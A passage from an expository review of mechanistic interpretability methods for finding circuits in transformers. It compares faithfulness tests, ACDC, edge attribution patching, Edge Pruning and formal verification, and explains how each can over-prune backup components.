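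They also set three stricter tests, which don't ask how a circuit compares with random ones of a given size:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each outperform the other about equally often, which here means on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is switched off, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
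- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
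| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass every test, so passing is possible. Both circuits from GPT-2 small fail all the tests. The induction and docstring circuits, which come from much smaller transformers, do somewhat better.

A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's would fail the equivalence test, although the error hardly matters, while a circuit that is 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real one.

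Failing the minimality test might suggest that the circuits from GPT-2 small contain too many edges rather than too few. Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit without making either noticeably less faithful. They take this as evidence that researchers could improve both circuits considerably.

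But the result also shows how much a researcher could prune without seeing a problem in the score. Some of the edges may be superfluous, while others may matter only on different prompts or when another part of the model fails, as with the backup heads. The faithfulness score doesn't distinguish these cases. For the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness also rose and fell as edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues connect to the heads that work against the right answer. A researcher who stopped pruning at one of the high points would report a smaller circuit that scored better than some larger ones.

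Removing a circuit can produce misleading scores too. For both GPT-2 small circuits, Shi and colleagues found that replacing only the circuit's edges with corrupted values did more damage than replacing every edge in the model. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Several perfect circuits

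Suppose a small network has to output 1 when both its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons that each detect this, and the output is correct if at least one of them is active. A circuit with either neuron alone makes no errors, so a minimal circuit keeps only one of them, but no measure of performance on this task can determine which. With ten such neurons, any circuit that includes at least one of them makes no errors, so there are 1,023 error-free circuits, ten of which are minimal.

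Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several circuits could each reproduce a trained network's behaviour without error. The networks, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as MLPs trained on logical functions, were small enough to check every possible explanation. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

Choosing a circuit didn't settle the explanation either, because one circuit could fit several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network also left several possible explanations, because more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

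Many circuits can therefore get a perfect score, even before the researcher allows for errors. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, and refer to a framework that requires it to meet several criteria. Adding criteria narrows the choice of circuits. In the network with two neurons, for example, switching off the first neuron in the full network would show that the second can do the job. But a researcher has to think of that experiment, and would have no reason to run it based on the score alone.

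Researchers can't check the largest networks exhaustively, but there are signs of the same problem in them. Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits for rating texts in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the larger models, using a different part of the data changed the highest-ranked edges, but the components stayed largely the same. They suggest that these models send the information along several equivalent routes. If so, a researcher who keeps only the top edges will keep whichever route happens to score highest on that sample.

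### Different edges, same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the circuits they found within each model describe the same mechanism even though their edges differ. Part of the evidence is that the edges shared by most conditions were nearly sufficient in every model but the smallest.

The researchers also tested the edges found for only one frequency group, by adding each group's edges to those common to all conditions. If these edges did something special for rare tokens, they should help mainly with rare tokens. But the improvement on the other groups was 81% to 97% as large as the improvement on the group the edges came from, so the edges were useful for copying in general.

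In another experiment, which didn't rely on the circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the final position of one sequence and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first sequence at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same frequency group. The model therefore seems to represent the answer in the same form for rare and common tokens.

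These results depend on the method being able to detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers trained to answer in two ways. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a fixed table it had memorised. In six models, switching off attention heads impaired only the copying, and switching off MLPs impaired only the memorised answers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from different samples of the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The researchers could therefore tell different mechanisms apart, at least in models trained to have them.

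The same general pattern appeared on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", but the study covers only one family of models. The researchers also treated each edge as either present or absent at all token positions, so they could have missed two groups using the same edge at different positions. They could reliably detect a special advantage for one frequency group only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

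Circuits with similar diagrams can also work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which a head in the indirect-object circuit kept its general role but carried different signals for different sentence templates. Comparing edges can therefore overstate or understate how much two circuits differ.

Two circuits can share a mechanism even if neither contains all of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three reasons why the edge lists differ. The pruning program may be unstable, several small subgraphs may perform the same computation, or the model may have several independent routes to the answer. Their results directly support the first two explanations and are compatible with the third. If the third is right, each circuit could leave out a route that the model has.

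Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero. Like the complement test described earlier, this doesn't rule out a second route that shares its early edges with the first. To check for one, researchers would have to switch off the parts where the circuits differ, separately and together, and measure whether the model can still copy.

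## Do automated methods prune more safely than people?

People tracing a circuit by hand can overlook a pale square on a heat map or skip a head's keys for lack of time. A program can avoid mistakes like these by testing every edge in the model and applying the same rule to each. But it still removes an edge when the removal hardly changes the output, and some edges the model relies on fit that description. Automated methods differ mainly in which of these edges they wrongly remove.

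### Deleting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. The researcher supplies the graph, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then works backwards from the output, as a person would.

1. Start with the full graph and sort its nodes from the output to the input.
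2. Take the next node and replace the signal on one of its incoming edges with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from the full model's output, using the KL divergence. If this distance has grown by less than $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

If $G$ is the full model and $H$ the circuit so far, ACDC deletes edge $e$ when

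$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

ACDC tests each edge with all earlier deletions in place, so it handles backups better than separate path patching scores do. In the earlier example, the logit difference is $3 \times \max(u, v)$, with $u = 1$ and $v = 0.9$. A researcher using separate scores and a cut-off of 0.5 would discard both heads. If ACDC applies the same cut-off to the fall in the logit difference, it deletes whichever head it visits first and keeps the other, which has become essential. The resulting circuit works, but it contains only one of the two routes, and which one depends on the visiting order.

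ACDC can also lose many small contributions, because the threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence but not the total increase. If 50 edges each add 0.009 to the divergence and $\tau$ is 0.01, ACDC deletes all 50 and the divergence reaches 0.45. If these include every edge leaving a head, ACDC also deletes every edge into that head. Tracing by hand loses these inputs in the same way.

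The rule also deletes any edge whose removal brings the circuit's output closer to the full model's. Suppose one edge raises the logit difference by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. If ACDC has already deleted the first, deleting the second restores the original value, so ACDC deletes both. This may be one reason automated circuits can leave out components that work against the right answer, as Andersen and colleagues warn.

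### What ACDC recovered

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This doesn't show how much of the hand-made circuit ACDC missed, because a circuit can include every type of component and still lack many of the individual components.

Conmy and colleagues measured, over a range of thresholds, the share of hand-found edges that ACDC recovered and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and a larger area under it means better agreement with the hand-found circuit. ACDC had a larger area than two older pruning methods on three of five tasks, including indirect-object identification and greater-than. But the area summarises results across many thresholds, and a researcher usually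 publishes a circuit from only one.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced signals with corrupted values. When it used zeros instead, it recovered one of the circuits perfectly at any threshold and, according to the paper, did the same for the other. Replacing the KL divergence with a task-specific measure gave a better docstring circuit but a worse indirect-object circuit. Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC is not robust.

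### Why the order matters

ACDC visits a node's inputs from later layers to earlier ones, and within a layer from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so when two heads in the same layer can replace each other, which one ACDC keeps is arbitrary too. Conmy and colleagues found one case where changing the order affected their results.

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) found that this sort of search often gets stuck. It studied a different kind of transformer, which reads numerical data and writes a formula that fits them, a task called symbolic regression. An algorithm swept backwards and forwards through the model, removing each head or MLP if performance barely fell, until it could remove no more. Its circuits were generally larger than those from a search that tested whole combinations of components. Two of the larger circuits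 also failed on new equations, although the corresponding circuits from the other search passed.

In this case, greedy pruning left too many components. A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) helps explain how that can happen. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts. One part passes on $x_2$, two pass on $x_1$, two output 1 if the inputs differ, and the last always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1. The matching pairs cancel, so the network always outputs $x_2$, and the first part alone would be enough. But removing one member of a pair leaves the other uncancelled, which changes the output. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore discard only the last part, whatever order it uses, and ends with five parts instead of one.

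Searching over combinations has its own weakness. Van Breda and Acar penalised circuits for performing worse than a target but not for performing better than the model. For the logarithm, one of their circuits ranked the right symbol first in 66% of cases, compared with 31% for the full model. Removing parts that lower the right symbol's rank can improve a circuit's score on this measure.

### Estimating every edge from one gradient

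ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead use Nanda's gradient approximation, which scores all the edges at once. The gradient measures how steeply the logit difference $L$ changes as the signal on an edge changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted signals gives the score

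$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\mathrm{corr}} - e_{\mathrm{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

The method, called edge attribution patching, ranks edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top $k$, so edges that oppose the right answer can stay in the circuit.

The estimate assumes that the slope at the clean signal stays the same all the way to the corrupted one. Suppose $L$ is the smaller of 3 and $6a$, where $a$ is a head's output, 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the head lowers $L$ from 3 to 0. But $L$ is flat near $a = 1$, so the gradient and the score are both zero, and the method discards the head's edge even though the whole answer depends on it.

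The KL divergence can't be used as the measure for the same reason. It is at its minimum of zero when the circuit is the intact model, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

As a remedy, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposes averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, the slope is 6 when $a$ is below 0.5 and 0 when it is above, so the average is 3, which is the correct effect.

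Averaging still misses a backup, however. In the example with $3 \times \max(u, v)$, the second head's output stays below the first head's as both rise from 0 to their clean values, so its gradient is zero throughout and the average is zero too. Edge attribution patching also scores every edge in the intact model, so unlike ACDC, it can't detect that a backup has become essential. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, likewise object that the scores ignore which other edges are present.

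Syed and colleagues compared the estimates from edge attribution patching with the effects measured by real patching on the docstring task. A linear fit to the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and on average the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. Yet edge attribution patching agreed with the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. On the docstring task, removing some edges by attribution and then running ACDC on the rest worked better still, but ACDC can't restore an edge that the first step removed.

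Ranking edges by their individual effects can mislead even when the effects are exact, so better estimates wouldn't solve the whole problem. Van Breda and Acar patched each component of their model separately, ranked the components by effect, and added them back to a fully patched model in that order. For the sine function, performance didn't improve until they had added more than 50 components, and a faithful circuit needed almost all the components.

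### Grading a program by a human's circuit

These comparisons score programs against the hand-made circuit, so if a person pruned too much, a program scores better by leaving out the same edges. Suppose a model uses 100 edges for a task and a person found only 60 of them. A program that returns the same 60 gets a perfect score, while one that correctly returns all 100 is counted as having 40 false positives.

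In the indirect-object circuit, the edges that Nainani and colleagues had to restore for sentences that repeat both names would count as errors if an automated method kept them, because the published circuit lacks them. A program that uses the same kind of patching as the original researchers, on the same kind of prompts, will probably make many of the same mistakes, so some agreement is to be expected even where both are wrong. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect.

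Andersen and colleagues came to doubt that there is a single correct circuit to use as the standard. On the docstring task, a pruning method found a slightly larger circuit than path patching did, with 52 heads instead of 46. It included only 72% of the heads that path patching had selected, yet it recovered 69% of the logit difference, compared with 65% for the path patching circuit.

Transformers compiled from known programs offer a better standard, since the researcher knows which edges the program uses. But these transformers probably contain few backup components, so a method can recover their circuits perfectly and still prune the backups in a trained model.

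### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, considers all the edges together. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. With $y_j$ as the clean output of component $j$ in the masked model and $\tilde{y}_j$ as its corrupted output, component $i$ receives

$$\sum_j \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

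A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 corrupts it. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Learning the masks together lets the program keep edges that work only in combination, which scoring each edge separately can miss.

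Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits on prompts that they had not used to find them, which earlier studies generally hadn't done. They report that Edge Pruning can match the faithfulness of earlier methods on GPT-2 small with less than half the edges. On indirect-object sentences from many templates, it needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for the same faithfulness. It also perfectly recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers.

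The smaller circuit is an improvement if the extra edges did nothing, because the diagram is easier to understand and nothing is lost. But if those edges formed a backup route, the circuit is just as faithful without them, and the penalty still favours removing them. A program that optimises this objective better will therefore remove backups more reliably. It will also remove edges that are not needed for the training prompts, even if they are important on other prompts.

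Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million edges, on a task of evaluating logical expressions. They found one circuit for prompts that give instructions and another for prompts that give solved examples. Each kept at most 0.04% of the edges, or about 1,550, and matched the full model's performance. The two circuits shared only 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, yet each also worked well on the other kind of prompt. More than a third of the smaller circuit's edges are therefore missing from another circuit that can do its task. Those edges could be superfluous, or the model could have alternative routes that neither circuit contains in full.

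If an automated circuit and a hand-pruned one are equally faithful, a completeness test might still show which was pruned more safely, because it compares how each circuit and the full model respond when the same components are removed. Yu and colleagues' complement test could miss a backup that depends on parts of the circuit, because the test removes those parts.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, learn masks for whole layers, heads, MLPs and individual neurons. They conclude that many neurons inside supposedly important components are irrelevant. Masking individual neurons could correct a weakness of coarser circuits, which keep or discard each MLP as a whole. They also find that GPT-2 needs all its MLPs for the indirect-object task but can do greater-than without most of them. Both results fit the earlier evidence. For example,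 the hand-made greater-than circuit includes only four of the twelve MLPs.

But the formula for their greater-than score counts only years more than ten above or below the starting year. A circuit could therefore lose the sharp boundary at the starting year, which is the point of the comparison, without changing the score. Their training does compare the whole output distribution, so the circuits may have kept the boundary anyway.

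### Edges that matter at one position

Most automated methods add up an edge's scores across all token positions, then keep or discard the edge as a whole. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes two resulting errors. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the method discards it, although it matters at both. An edge that scores 5 at each of 30 positions totals 150, so it ranks above an edge that scores 100 at the one position where it matters.

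*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* compares ways of combining attribution scores across positions for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Letting opposite scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and replacing the sum over positions with the largest score changed 17.5%. Using different samples of prompts with the same method changed only 3.9%. About one in six of the edges in a very small circuit can therefore depend on how the program handles positions.

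The proposed method scores each edge separately at each position, including connections that carry information from one position to another. On the greater-than task, it produced circuits that were much smaller but about as faithful. Much of this reduction is probably a real gain, because the circuit no longer has to include an edge at positions where that edge does nothing. Wang and colleagues had already distinguished positions by hand, so the method automates something people were already doing.

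Prompts of different lengths make this harder, because the same position can play a different role in each. The solution is to divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject, so that "war" and "Black Plague" count as the same position. A language model can choose and apply the labels. But the method adds the scores within a span and averages them over prompts, so opposite effects can still cancel. It also estimates effects from gradients, so it can fail where the gradient is zero.

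### Pruning before patching

Andersen and colleagues tried to reduce the compute that path patching needs by removing heads before the search begins. Their approach, Accelerated Path Patching, combines two quick scoring methods. One uses the size of a head's weights and activations. The other multiplies the weights by the difference between clean and corrupted activations, so it favours heads that respond to the task. Path patching then tests only the heads that at least one of the scoring methods kept.

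The first stage removed at least 56% of the heads in each case. The paper also calls 56% the average, but its results average about 65%. Computation time fell by 60% to 93% compared with ordinary path patching.

To see how many heads the accelerated version missed, Andersen and colleagues compared its circuits with those from their automatic path patching rule. Averaged over four models, it found 78% of the original heads on the greater-than task but only 52% on the pronoun task. The other three tasks fell in between.

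Two results from GPT-2 large show why that loss is hard to judge. On the indirect-object task, the accelerated circuit had 92 of the original circuit's 193 heads and no others. Recovery fell from 93% to 68%, so some of the missing heads clearly mattered. On the pronoun task, it had 23 of the original 73 heads, again with no others, but recovery rose from 74% to 80%. The higher score doesn't show whether the 50 missing heads were unnecessary or some of them worked against the right answer.

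On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 large, most of the loss occurred before path patching began. Only 53% of the original heads remained after the first stage, so no threshold in the second stage could have kept more than that.

Pruning can work better when the first cut keeps extra edges. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first remove the edges ranked lowest by attribution, then apply Edge Pruning to the rest. They compared circuits for the indirect-object task that kept about 6% of GPT-2 small's edges.

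| Method | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Both, one after the other | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

Attribution alone lost some of the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer attention away from the wrong name, while the combined method kept all four. Gu and colleagues explain that these heads matter in combination with others and get low scores individually. The attribution-only circuit still had a logit difference of 3.13, so someone looking only at its performance might not suspect that an important part of the mechanism was incomplete. The study covers only one task and one model, and the first threshold still needs tuning.

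### What a formal guarantee covers

All these methods test a circuit on a finite number of prompts. Hadad and colleagues instead use software that can prove statements about every input in a continuous region. They place the full network and the circuit side by side in one larger network, and the software checks whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. For an input region $Z$, with everything outside circuit $C$ fixed at values $\alpha$, it tries to prove that

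$$\| f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

A second guarantee keeps the input fixed and covers every value the discarded parts could take on inputs from a region. It addresses the problem that a circuit's score can depend on whether the researcher replaces discarded signals with zeros or averages.

The experiments used image classifiers, with circuits of neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search twice, once testing each deletion on sampled images and once requiring a proof. The table gives the average circuit size, the share of sampled circuits that held up throughout the region, and the average time to find a certified circuit.

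| Dataset | Size, by sampling | Held up throughout the region | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that passed on the sampled images failed on slightly altered ones. The certified circuits averaged only one to three more components, so the ordinary search had apparently removed a few parts that mattered when the input changed slightly. This is some of the clearest evidence that testing on samples leads to over-pruning.

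The second guarantee didn't generally require larger circuits. On MNIST, the certified circuits averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 when the search used zeros, so a more reliable circuit can be smaller.

None of this yet applies to language models. The largest certified circuits averaged about 66 filters, whereas GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges. Hadad and colleagues say that current verification software is still limited for state-of-the-art models. A continuous region around an image also has an obvious meaning, since every pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Names in a sentence don't change gradually, so a guarantee for small changes to their embeddings wouldn't cover a sentence that mentions Mary twice.

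A certified circuit can also omit a backup. Hadad and colleagues define several kinds of minimal circuit, including subset-minimal circuits, in which removing any part or group of parts breaks the required match with the model. If two neurons can each do the whole job, a subset-minimal circuit must omit at least one of them.

Their method could also help reveal what a circuit is missing. To find the smallest possible circuit, they search for blocking sets, which are groups of components chosen so that every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group. If a whole blocking set is removed, the full model no longer matches its original behavior. If removing either of two components alone does no harm but removing both does, the two probably back each other up. The researcher could then report both instead of keeping one without mentioning the other.

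Checking every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 runs per prompt pair, compared with 28,658 to path-patch every connection between heads and about 528 million to check every pair of edges. Checking pairs of heads could expose backups that single-edge scores can't. It would still miss groups of three or more interchangeable heads, and the results wouldn't prove anything about untested prompts.
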